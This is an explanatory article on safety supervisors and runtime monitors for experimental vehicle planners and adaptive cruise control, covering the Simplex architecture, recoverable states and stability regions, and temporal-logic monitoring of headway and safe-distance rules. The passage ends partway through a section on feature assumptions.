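# Supervisors that check experimental vehicle planners and cruise-control systems and override them

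## What is a supervisor, and what are its parts?

In automated driving, a supervisor is a small trusted component that checks the output of another component and can override it. The other component is usually a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds, or an adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed but slows to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead. Engineers add a supervisor when they cannot prove that the other component is safe, for instance because a neural network produces its output. Researchers also use the terms "safety filter" and "run time assurance" for much the same thing.

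A new planner may do well in simulation and over thousands of miles of real driving. During a test on a public road, it may still command the car to accelerate toward a stopped truck if it meets a traffic situation that the earlier driving did not include. If failures occur independently at a rate R per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than R, a tester must drive about 3/R miles without a failure, the distance at which that chance falls to 5 per cent.

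In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (cited in the engineering.com article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). They concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, so test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence. Miles driven before a substantial change to the planner are also poor evidence about the new version.

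Testers can concentrate on difficult scenarios instead of driving more miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) raises the open questions of when to stop testing and how much risk remains afterwards. Scenario tests might mostly find faults that would appear once in 5,000 years of driving, and fixing those could improve safety less than fixing a few faults that appear every five years.

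With a supervisor, engineers can test an experimental planner before they know how often it fails. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that checking the supervisor is generally easier than checking the planner, because the supervisor does not have to drive well. The check does not get harder as the planner becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it each time they change the planner. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the component the supervisor oversees.

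### The control loop and the three parts

An automated car repeats the same loop many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and radar measure the surroundings and the car's own motion. Perception software turns the measurements into objects with positions and speeds, and predicts where they will go. The planner picks a behaviour, such as staying in the lane, and then a trajectory, a path with a time and speed for each point. A controller computes the steering, throttle and brake inputs needed to follow the trajectory, and the actuators apply them. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides the work in essentially this way.

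Adaptive cruise control (ACC) has a shorter control loop than a planner. A radar or camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The controller uses these measurements and the driver's set speed to compute a single acceleration value, which the engine and brakes deliver. The driver or another system steers. ACC is easier to supervise than a planner because it doesn't choose a path.

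The supervisor can sit just before the actuators, where it checks one command at a time, or between the planner and the controller, where it checks a trajectory. In either place it has three parts. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) found these parts in a wide range of methods that seem unrelated.

- The monitor takes the current state of the car and its surroundings, together with the proposed command or trajectory, and judges whether the proposal is safe.
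- The decision rule, which Hsu and colleagues call the intervention scheme, determines what happens next: the proposal goes through, or the supervisor alters or replaces it.
- The fallback is the trusted action, controller or trajectory that the supervisor uses after a rejection. Braking in the current lane is the usual example.

The fallback matters even in cycles when it does not run. In a simple design that Hsu and colleagues describe, the monitor simulates the car executing the proposed command for one cycle and then switching to the fallback. If the fallback would bring the car safely to rest, the command goes through. Otherwise the supervisor applies the fallback immediately, which is safe because the previous cycle's check covered this same switch. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this reasoning to hold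 from cycle to cycle: the car starts in a state that the fallback can keep safe, the supervisor rejects every command that fails the monitor's check, and the fallback's own commands pass it. The argument does not depend on how the planner chooses its commands.

A good fallback can be hard to find. Törngren and colleagues note that stopping in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel may be dangerous, so they want the supervisor to be capable of several manoeuvres, including pulling over to the side of the road. Such a supervisor needs a modest driving ability of its own, which makes it harder to verify.

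### Recoverable states

Suppose a safety rule says the car must never come within two metres of another vehicle. The states that obey the rule form the constraint set. A supervisor that waited for a breach of the rule would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. Under a rule against collisions, the car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

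The supervisor therefore needs a stricter condition, which is that the state is recoverable. From a recoverable state, the fallback can still avoid every forbidden state, given the stated assumptions. Let F be the set of forbidden states and D the set of disturbances that the designers allow for, such as hard braking by the vehicle ahead. A state x₀ is recoverable if, under the fallback, the later states x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on all stay out of F for every sequence of disturbances in D. The supervisor tries to keep the car in a safe set, which is a set of recoverable states. From each state in the safe set, some available command must keep the car inside it.

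A car at speed v that can brake at a rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the wall is 42 metres away, the state is recoverable, with two metres to spare. In this example, the supervisor checks commands every tenth of a second, and the planner now requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Over the next tenth of a second the car would cover 2.01 metres, and from its new speed it would need another 40.8 metres to stop. The total of about 42.8 metres is more than the distance to the wall, so the supervisor has to reject the command now.

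A real supervisor must act even earlier, because sensors and brakes take time to respond. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, lists enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays as one requirement for safe switching.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the road, the fallback and the assumptions. If the surface is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres, and a supervisor that still uses the dry-road braking figure will pass commands that lead to a crash. A fallback that can steer as well as brake may prevent a crash in states where braking alone would not.

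It is easy to find a safe set, since a parked car that never moves is in one, but harder to find a large one. Hsu and colleagues recall early prototype cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. The largest possible safe set contains every state from which some control policy could keep the car safe. The standard numerical method for computing it becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and modelling a car with a few neighbours in traffic takes more than that. So practical supervisors mostly use smaller sets and intervene more often than necessary.

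Some supervisors guarantee safety only with a stated probability, rather than for every disturbance in D. Hsu and colleagues consider that reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but doubtful for a car. A statistical assessment can miss rare, extreme events, as test-driving can.

### Four varieties

The simplest variety is a passive monitor, which records when a proposed command breaks a rule but does not intervene. It is not a full supervisor because it has no fallback and cannot block or change the command, but developers can use it to collect evidence about a prototype while a person or a proven system drives.

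A switching supervisor replaces the planner's command with that of another controller. The classic form is the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a trusted controller takes over from an unverified one before the state becomes unrecoverable. Switching can leave the planner in control until the car reaches the edge of the safe set. But if the planner keeps moving the car toward that edge, control may switch back and forth and make the car move erratically, as both Hsu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe.

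A correcting supervisor instead replaces the planner's command with the closest permitted one, which it finds in each cycle by solving a small optimisation problem. This usually gives smoother motion. Some designs fall between switching and correcting. The basic supervisor in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors how much room would remain if the car started to brake now. When that margin falls below a threshold, it blends the driving policy's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio.

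The remaining kind of supervisor accepts or rejects a whole trajectory. One method in the review by Hsu and colleagues calculates in advance how far the car might stray from each candidate trajectory. During the drive, it rules out every candidate from which the car could not stop without a collision, and the planner chooses among the rest. This kind of check can catch a dangerous lane change before the wheels turn, when the first steering command would still look harmless on its own.

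### Least restrictive and minimally deviating supervision

A supervisor should interfere only when it must. *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)* (Altché, Qian and de La Fortelle, 2017) gives two precise definitions of this requirement. The supervisor in the paper is a roadside computer that oversees several human-driven cars where their paths conflict, for example at a motorway merge or a roundabout. The unsafe commands come from drivers rather than a planner, but the definitions apply directly to planners too.

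Every half second, the supervisor receives a combined request r, which lists the acceleration each driver wants. Let A be the set of commands that the cars can follow for the next half second without colliding or making a later collision unavoidable.

- A least restrictive supervisor outputs a command u in A, with u = r whenever r is itself in A.
- A minimally deviating supervisor outputs the command u in A that makes the distance ‖u − r‖ as small as possible.

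Every minimally deviating supervisor is also least restrictive, because the safe command closest to a safe request is the request itself. A least restrictive supervisor overrides only requests that would lead to an unsafe state, but it may replace them with any safe command, even one far from the request, so it is not always minimally deviating.

Staying close to the planner's request in each cycle does not guarantee a gentle stop. In the wall example, the safe accelerations run from −5 to 0 metres per second squared, and the planner has requested +2. A least restrictive supervisor may brake at full force, but a minimally deviating one must choose 0. A tenth of a second later, the car is 40 metres from the wall, still travelling at 20 metres per second, and it must brake at full force to avoid the wall.

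Both properties also depend on which commands count as safe. Altché and colleagues count a command as safe if it has a safe continuation, whereas a supervisor that relies on only one fallback accepts fewer commands. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares supervisors by the set of states in which each leaves the command unchanged. A supervisor with a larger set intervenes less often. Some correcting supervisors also limit how quickly the car may approach the edge of the safe set. They can alter a command that would have kept the car inside the set, so they are not least restrictive in the sense above, even though each correction is as small as their rule permits.

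Altché and colleagues wanted the supervisor to deviate little from what drivers request, so that drivers would accept it. They contrast this with railways, where every train in an area may brake when an incident occurs. Their program minimises a weighted sum of the squared differences between requested and actual accelerations, and it can favour an ambulance by giving it a higher weight. A computer cannot check an infinite future, but they prove that a finite look-ahead is enough if it leaves every car time either to stop safely or to clear the conflict area. For a single car to stop, the look-ahead must cover its top speed divided by its braking rate, plus one time step. At 20 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared, that is 4.5 seconds, and queues of cars need longer.

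The supervisor prevented every collision in a simulated merge of six cars whose drivers held constant speeds and ignored one another. At an intersection and a roundabout, the computation finished within the half-second step in 90 per cent of cases with up to about ten cars. All the tests were simulations, using a vehicle model that left out friction between tyre and road, and the method assumes that every car carries the equipment. The tests show that the optimisation is feasible at this scale, but not that it would protect cars on a real road.

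### Other uses of the word

Test cars often carry a human safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when something looks wrong. People sometimes call this supervision, but the driver's judgement follows no fixed rule that an engineer could verify, and the driver reacts slowly. Altché and colleagues put a typical reaction time at one second, during which the car in the example travels 20 metres.

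Ordinary automatic emergency braking is closer to a supervisor because it can override whoever is driving. It normally reacts to an obstacle and the time left before impact. It does not check a planner's next command against a set of recoverable states, and in many situations it can only make a collision less severe. A supervisor may use emergency braking as its fallback.

Control engineers also use the term "supervisor" in supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems that change through discrete events, such as a machine starting, finishing or breaking down. In the theory's original formulation, a supervisor can forbid certain events but cannot force one to happen, whereas a vehicle supervisor must be able to make the car brake.

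## Where did the supervisor architecture come from?

The supervisor architecture began in factories and defence systems, where engineers needed to change control software without stopping the plant, which in control engineering means the physical system that the software controls. A car can also be a plant in this sense. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the problem and proposed a solution, the Simplex architecture, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

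Sha and colleagues gave the example of a factory whose research department had found a way to improve a product's yield and quality. The change worked on a pilot plant and needed only simple modifications to the control software, but the line manager refused to install it. The technician who wrote the software had left the company, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Sha and colleagues thought such caution was reasonable, but it left factories and armed forces with outdated equipment. They wanted engineers to be able to install new software without any errors in it harming the plant.

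### The upgrade paradox

The standard way to make a control system reliable was to run copies of the same program on several computers and act on the majority output. Voting protects against a broken computer, but not against an error in the program's design, because every copy contains the same error.

Voting also hinders upgrades. Suppose three computers run the same controller, and an engineer installs a better one on the first computer. Whenever its commands differ from the old controller's, the other two computers outvote it, so the upgrade has no effect. If the engineer installs the new controller on two computers, they outvote the third, and any error in the new program reaches the plant. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

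They addressed this by checking whether each controller meets the same requirements, instead of comparing the controllers' outputs. Two systems that both meet the requirements are analytically redundant, even if they behave differently. For example, an oxygen mask is analytically redundant to an aircraft's pressurised cabin, since either can keep a passenger alive.

For a control system, the requirements cover the input data, the commands and the state of the plant. They don't restrict how the controller works internally, so the same approach can later be used with a neural network. Engineers can also compare the new controller's commands with those of a reference controller. When the plant is far from its target state, any reasonable controller pushes it hard towards that state, so a strong disagreement between the two suggests a fault.

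### Three classes of state and a safety unit

Sha and colleagues divide the states of the plant into three classes:

- Operational states are those the plant needs to pass through to do its job.
- Mishap states involve damage or injury.
- Hazardous states are all the others.

The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states. For someone walking near a cliff, it is the distance to the edge. When a system moves in discrete steps, the margin can be the number of hazardous states it must pass through before a mishap. A childproof medicine bottle has one such state, in which the user has pushed the cap down but not yet turned it.

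Mishap states are forbidden states in the earlier sense. A hazardous state may still be recoverable, but the safety margin does not show whether it is. Later versions of Simplex used a stability region to determine this.

If the plant does not fail safely on its own, the design adds a safety unit, a trusted and privileged program that contains a safety controller. The new control programs can communicate directly only with one another and with the safety unit. The safety unit handles all their other communication, which can include the connection to the actuators, so it can keep a faulty program from driving the plant out of its operational states.

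A new program can also use too much processor time. Giving the safety unit a higher priority lets it run even when another program is stuck in a loop. Each subsystem normally runs in its own area of memory, which limits the damage from programming errors.

### Installing a new controller in stages

An upgrade replaces one software unit with another while the plant keeps running. The procedure has four steps:

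1. The system creates the new unit while the old one remains in control.
2. The new unit receives live inputs and any stored information that it needs, and starts computing commands. The system monitors these commands but does not use them.
3. The upgrade manager waits for the new unit's output to synchronise or settle.
4. The system turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's. It can then delete the old unit.

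The system waits before switching because a controller that starts without information about the plant's recent motion may make the plant lurch. If engineers replace several units together, the system waits for all of them to settle and then switches them at the same moment. If any switch fails, the system can return to the old units.

The new unit runs under a passive monitor while its output is unused. Engineers can see whether it crashes or produces strange commands, but they cannot yet tell how the plant would respond to them, because the old unit is still in control.

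Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer balances upright by moving a cart beneath it. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any errors they liked at the application level. They report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. They do not give the number of trials or list the errors, so the demonstration illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it works.

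A second prototype used three computers. One, the leader, controlled the plant, and the others checked whether it met the requirements. If a majority of them found a violation, they removed the leader and chose another. This let a single upgraded computer take control and improve performance, which was impossible under majority voting on outputs.

Once a violation becomes detectable, the group removes the leader within twice the longest sampling period among the three computers. If that period is 50 milliseconds, removal takes at most 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels two metres. This time is measured from when the violation becomes detectable, which may be later than the software error itself. The computers need not run in step, and synchronising them would not reduce the worst-case delay.

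The three-computer design tolerates any number of application errors in the complex control software. It also tolerates malicious behaviour confined to one computer, even by someone with full administrative access to it. If the group loses one computer, the other two continue as a pair.

### One complex controller and one simple one

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied Simplex to a chemical vapour deposition system used to make semiconductors. *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) showed that analytically redundant controllers let engineers upgrade real-time control software while it runs.

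Sha gave the architecture its best-known form in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's slides on the article, the unverified component is a high-performance controller, and the fallback is a high-assurance controller, which is simple but performs less well. Decision logic, which combines the monitor and the decision rule, switches between them.

The article also explains why a team should put its effort into a simple core instead of writing several complex programs. In Sha's model, the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is

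R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Suppose that kCt is 1 and E is 10. A single program then has a reliability of about 0.905. If the team divides its effort equally among three versions, each has a reliability of only 0.741. A majority vote succeeds when at least two versions work, which has a probability of 0.833. The vote does worse than the single program, even if failures in the three versions are independent.

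If the system can check each answer perfectly and try another version when one is wrong, it fails only when all three versions fail, and its reliability rises to 0.983. However, perfect checks are hard to build.

For some tasks, there is a good way to check the result. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A small trusted program can ensure that the fast one only rearranges the items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

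A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha points out that the supervisor can accept the command anyway, as long as the resulting state would stay within the simple controller's stability margin.

Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

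### The stability region

To decide when to switch, engineers write down the plant's limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance. They then look for a safe set inside those limits for the high-assurance controller.

Let x be a column of numbers that describes how far the plant is from its target state, and let x' be the same numbers written as a row. For a plant with a linear model, engineers look for a symmetric matrix P that combines these numbers into a single value,

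V(x) = x'Px.

The function V = x'Px is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Engineers choose P so that V falls over time whenever the high-assurance controller is running. A state that starts in the region V ≤ 1 then stays there and moves towards the target. In two dimensions the region is an ellipse. If it lies entirely within the plant's limits, every state in it is recoverable. Engineers use numerical optimisation to find the largest such region.

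For a simple cruise-control example, let d be the number of metres by which the gap to the vehicle ahead falls short of its target, and let v be the closing speed in metres per second. The vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, and the high-assurance controller brakes at 0.1d + 0.5v metres per second squared (a negative value means that it accelerates). One suitable function is

V = 0.01d² + 0.04dv + 0.08v².

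Under this controller, V changes at a rate of −0.004d² − 0.016dv − 0.04v², which is negative everywhere except at the target. When the gap is five metres too short, V is 0.97 if the gap is closing at two metres per second, just inside the region, but only 0.17 if it is opening at that speed. V therefore depends on the car's motion as well as its distance from the vehicle ahead.

Engineers must also check that the region stays within the limits. If a limit has the form a'x ≤ 1, where a is a column of known numbers, the region stays within it when a'P⁻¹a ≤ 1. Suppose the gap must never be more than 15 metres short. Then a is (1/15, 0) and a'P⁻¹a is 200/225, or about 0.89, so the region is acceptable. The largest shortfall in the region is about 14.1 metres.

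The high-performance controller can make V rise, and the decision logic checks V only once per control period. Suppose that V can rise by at most 0.08 in one period, whatever the controller commands. A state at 0.90 can reach at most 0.98 by the next check, so the high-performance controller may continue. A state at 0.94 could reach 1.02, outside the region, so the decision logic must switch now. The high-performance controller may therefore continue only if V is at most 0.92. If switching took two periods, the limit would be 0.84.

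The inverted pendulum used a similar buffer. According to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), the simple controller could keep the rod upright in one region, and the complex controller could run in a smaller one.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on a correct model of the plant, because engineers use the model to calculate both P and the largest possible rise in V. Some chemical processes have no precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

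Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switch, that the simple fallback controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for. The supervisor also depends on accurate measurements. Crenshaw points out that the early pendulum prototype could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty sensor.

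A physical fault can invalidate the model while the plant is running. In *RSimplex* (2018), Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha give the example of a pendulum cart whose damaged wheels increase friction, so the cart responds differently to the same command. The decision logic may still calculate a value of 0.90, but the old region no longer shows whether the simple controller can recover. The wet road in the earlier braking example creates the same problem.

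RSimplex makes two changes to the original design. It adds a second monitor, which estimates how much the plant's actual motion differs from what the model predicts for the commands sent. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the decision logic switches to the fallback even if the state is still inside the region. The second change is that the fallback compensates for part of the estimated difference. The decision logic switches at the boundary of a smaller region to leave room for the remaining error.

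Wang and colleagues tested the design on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion. With the fallback turned off, a physical fault made the aircraft unstable. The new monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of 5,000 runs with different starting states and fault times. It missed a fault whose effects varied too quickly for its filter. The switch at the region's boundary still protects the aircraft from such a fault, but the aircraft takes longer to settle.

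In another simulation, a software fault made the high-performance controller issue random commands from 0.25 seconds on. The aircraft's state reached the boundary at 0.56 seconds, and the fallback took over. Physical faults followed at one and two seconds, but the fallback still brought the aircraft back towards its target state.

These results support RSimplex. However, the simulations did not test the original Simplex fallback against a physical fault, so the claim that the original would fail after one rests on argument. The proof also requires known bounds on the effects of physical faults and assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it would not cover a car whose brakes had failed.

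### From laboratory cars to road vehicles

In the 2000s, a University of Illinois laboratory applied Simplex to model cars, which it located with an overhead vision system and controlled over a network. When Crenshaw joined the project in 2004, the cars sometimes collided. She applied Simplex to the vision system so that it gave a confidence level for each car's position, and other software stopped any car whose position was too uncertain. In trials, the system reported the cars' positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure how many collisions were prevented.

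A car in traffic also needs a safe region that can change during the drive. In 2014, Bak and colleagues extended Simplex with real-time reachability analysis, which calculates during operation which states the system could enter. Later, Neural Simplex provided a way to return control to a learned controller, and Black-Box Simplex checked a sequence of planned commands.

By 2018, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues had described supervisors for highly automated road vehicles. A vehicle's fallback needed several manoeuvres, whereas the pendulum's simple controller only had to keep a rod upright.

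Handling safety limits that change during a drive was still a research problem in 2025. Shen and Wang (2025), in *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, note that the conventional architecture assumes engineers know the forbidden states at design time. On a road, another vehicle can cut in and make a previously safe position dangerous. Shen and Wang keep the fallback controller but give it a new target state, which moves and resizes the stability region. In numerical simulations, their method restored the safety guarantee within the 1.5-second deadline in 49.44 per cent of cases, while redesigning the controller never did.

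## How can a monitor test a prototype without taking control?

Every test needs a way to decide whether the resulting behaviour was acceptable, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a program that adds two numbers, the oracle can be the known sum, but a cruise control rarely has a single right answer. When a car catches up with a slow truck, one ACC may brake early and gently while another brakes later and harder, and both may be safe. An engineer could judge each recording by eye, but that is slow, and two engineers may disagree.

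A passive monitor can serve as a partial oracle. Engineers write rules that acceptable behaviour must obey, and the monitor checks every recording against them. A violation means that either the prototype or the rule needs attention. A recording without violations shows only that the car broke none of the listed rules.

In the Simplex upgrade procedure, a monitor observed a new controller while the controller's commands went unused. A test oracle can also observe a prototype while it is driving, which lets the oracle evaluate how the vehicle responds.

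### A prototype cruise control on a simulator

In *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing*, Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman (2014) used a monitor to check a prototype full-speed-range ACC without taking control of it. This type of ACC can follow the vehicle ahead down to a standstill. They ran the tests on a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, which connects real control hardware to a computer that simulates the rest of the car and the traffic. The hardware receives simulated sensor readings, and its commands move only the simulated car, so a mistake causes no physical damage.

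The researchers had limited access to the source code and treated the ACC largely as a black box. Their monitor read only the messages already sent over the vehicle's internal network, which the car's electronic units use to share values such as speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The safety rules therefore had to describe behaviour visible in those messages. One rule concerned headway, the time the car would take at its present speed to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead. If headway fell below 1.0 second, it had to rise back above that threshold within five seconds.

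Uneventful driving may never test such a rule, so Kane and colleagues also injected faults at the ACC's interfaces. Each fault lasted 20 seconds, long enough for the monitor to evaluate a five-second rule while the fault was still present. The monitor found violations of the safety rules. These violations show weaknesses in how the prototype handles bad input, but not how often it would break the rules in normal traffic.

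The team then applied the monitor to logs from a real prototype vehicle. The monitor did all its checking offline, so it could not have warned anyone during a drive. Kane and colleagues listed the differences between the simulator and the real vehicle among the problems still to solve. Sensor noise is one possible difference. With a real distance sensor, the measured headway may flicker around 1.0 second when the true headway is steady.

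Having so few signals caused two other problems. The monitor had to infer the ACC's intended action, because a network message might show, for example, that engine torque is rising without showing whether the ACC or the driver requested it. The monitor also needed time to settle after a change of mode. When the ACC starts to follow a different vehicle, the measured gap can jump from 60 metres to 20 in one reading, and a rule about how fast the gap shrinks would treat the jump as a very rapid approach.

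### The headway rule in numbers

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 16 metres behind another vehicle. Its headway is 16/20, or 0.8 seconds, so the five-second limit starts to run.

If the vehicle ahead stays at 20 metres per second and the ACC promptly slows the car to 19, the gap grows by one metre each second. After three seconds the gap is 19 metres, or exactly 1.0 second of headway at the new speed. The car passes the threshold just after that and obeys the rule. If the ACC slows the car only to 19.5 metres per second, the gap after five seconds is 18.5 metres and the headway is still 0.95 seconds, so the car breaks the rule.

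The five-second grace period is useful because another driver may cut in and shorten the headway. The ACC should then restore the gap without braking violently.

### Temporal logic and the signed margin

To check a rule automatically, engineers need to write it unambiguously. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2018), Watanabe, Kang and colleagues chose a version called signal temporal logic for their work at a Toyota research centre, partly because driver-assistance requirements often contain deadlines.

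The simplest formulas in this logic compare a measured signal with a number, such as h > 1.0, where h is the headway in seconds. The basic operator for time is "until". The formula "A until B", with a window from a to b seconds, is true if B becomes true at some moment in the window and A holds up to that moment. Two more operators follow from it:

- F, or "eventually", means that a condition becomes true at some moment in the window.
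- G, or "always", means that a condition is true at every moment in the window.

The headway rule then becomes

G( h < 1.0 → F[0,5] h > 1.0 ).

In words, whenever headway is below 1.0 second during the drive, it rises above 1.0 second within the next five seconds.

Many monitors also calculate a signed margin, called robustness, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a slight violation from a gross one. The margin is positive when the signal obeys the rule and negative when the signal breaks it, and its size shows by how much. For the condition h > 1.0, the margin is h − 1.0. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two margins, and "and" takes the smaller. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, and "always" takes the smallest.

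For the headway rule the calculation turns out to be simple. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the margin at a given moment is the larger of two numbers: the present headway minus 1.0, and the greatest headway in the next five seconds minus 1.0. The second number already includes the present moment, so it is never the smaller one. The margin is therefore

(greatest headway in the next five seconds) − 1.0.

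The car that slowed to 19 metres per second had a headway of 21/19, or about 1.11 seconds, at the end of the window, so its margin was about +0.11 seconds. The car that slowed to 19.5 metres per second had a margin of −0.05 seconds. The margin for the whole drive is the smallest margin at any moment.

Watanabe and colleagues found the margin useful for debugging their controller models. They also note that vehicle signals are noisy, so it helps to know whether a car satisfied a rule clearly or only barely.

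The formula also shows that the headway rule ignores how short the headway becomes before it recovers. Suppose another car cuts in two metres ahead at 20 metres per second, leaving a headway of 0.1 seconds, and the ACC restores it to 1.11 seconds within the limit. The margin is still +0.11 seconds. A second rule would have to set an absolute minimum headway. A stationary car also needs separate treatment, because headway is the gap divided by the speed, which is undefined when the speed is zero.

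### Checking while the data arrive

When headway drops to 0.8 seconds, a monitor running during the drive cannot reach a verdict until later readings arrive. Such monitors therefore use only rules with a finite time limit, so that every check eventually produces a verdict.

In *A case study on runtime monitoring of an autonomous research vehicle*, Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2015) developed a monitoring algorithm called EgMon, which passively observes the vehicle's network. It turns the values it sees into statements that are either true or false, such as "headway is above 1.0 second", and uses metric temporal logic to put time limits on them. Engineers don't have to add code to the vehicle's software, which matters when a supplier provides a component as a sealed product.

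EgMon checks eagerly, which means it decides whether a rule has been violated as soon as it has enough readings to tell. For example, a rule might require an ACC to stay off for five seconds after a fault warning. If the ACC comes back on after 0.2 seconds, an eager monitor can report the violation then, whereas a monitor that always waits for the end of the window reports it 4.8 seconds later. Eager checking helps less with the headway rule. The monitor can conclude that the rule was satisfied as soon as headway recovers, but it cannot report a violation before the five seconds are up, because headway might still recover.

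The researchers evaluated EgMon on logs from tests of the autonomous research vehicle, and it detected violations of several safety requirements. The algorithm is designed for live use, but this evidence comes from recorded drives. In the doctoral thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), Kane replayed logs from a vehicle network to an embedded monitor at their original speed, and the monitor kept up with the data.

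More recent tools also run fast enough. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that ran alongside Apollo, an automated driving system, in a simulated city. It detected violations an average of 2.1 milliseconds after the sensor measurement, including network transmission time. A car at 20 metres per second travels about four centimetres in that time. The monitor's memory use depends on the longest time limit in its rules, not the length of the drive, so it can run indefinitely.

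### Tuning an experimental ACC

A signed margin can also help engineers choose between versions of a prototype. In *Runtime Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems in CARLA*, Zapridou, Bartocci and Katsaros built an experimental ACC in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and connected it to a monitoring library called rtamt. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds and paused after each while the monitor calculated. The monitor therefore could not slow the controller down, but this setup does not show whether the monitor could keep up in a moving car.

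The main rule was that the gap must exceed a safe distance, which the system recalculated at every step. At that distance, the following car can still stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 9.8 metres per second squared. The calculation assumes that the following car may accelerate at up to 5.4 metres per second squared for one step, and then brakes at only 2.9. When both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the safe distance is about 51 metres.

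The safe-distance rule is much stricter than the headway rule in the 2014 study. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres gives 1.5 seconds of headway, which comfortably passes the headway rule but is 21 metres short of the safe distance. One sound monitor can therefore pass a drive that another fails, if their designers made different assumptions about braking.

Zapridou and colleagues compared two tunings of the ACC's controller, which reacted to the difference between the target speed and the actual speed. Three numbers, called gains, determined how strongly it reacted to the present difference, the accumulated past difference and the difference's rate of change. The gains were 1, 1 and 0.0005 in the first tuning and 2, 0.01 and 0.4 in the second. Each version followed another car through streets with junctions, stop signs and traffic lights.

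With the first tuning, the ACC strongly violated the safe-distance rule when the cars stopped at the second traffic light. The violation lasted more than 300 steps, or over 15 seconds. With the second tuning, it violated the rule slightly at the same point and quickly corrected itself. In further simulations of similar routes, the first tuning broke the rule at the second light and at every later long stop, while the second did not have this problem. The researchers chose the second tuning.

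The comparison supports that choice, but it does not show which of the three gains made the difference, because they all changed at once. Red-light durations also differed slightly between the runs. The controller and the monitor used the same safe-distance formula, so if it were wrong, the controller would aim for the wrong gap and the monitor would not flag it.

The team then checked the chosen version against two performance requirements. One limited how hard the car could brake unless the vehicle ahead had recently braked hard too, and the ACC met it, though sometimes only narrowly. The other required that the vehicle ahead not pull away at more than 1.5 metres per second, with exceptions for a distant vehicle and for a car stopping at a sign or red light. The ACC violated this requirement after stop signs and when lights turned green, because it set off later than the car in front. Zapridou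 and colleagues regarded these violations as a normal result of city driving and did not count them against the design.

### Checking the assumptions behind a design

Rules can also describe what a component relies on the rest of the car to do. Watanabe and colleagues studied two driver-assistance features that could conflict. One holds the brakes of a stationary car when a vehicle is about to hit it from behind, to keep the impact from pushing it into a junction. If the driver presses the accelerator to escape, this feature releases the brakes and relies on the engine to respond to the pedal. The other feature treats a sudden press of the accelerator in a stationary or slow car as a mistake and cuts the engine's power.

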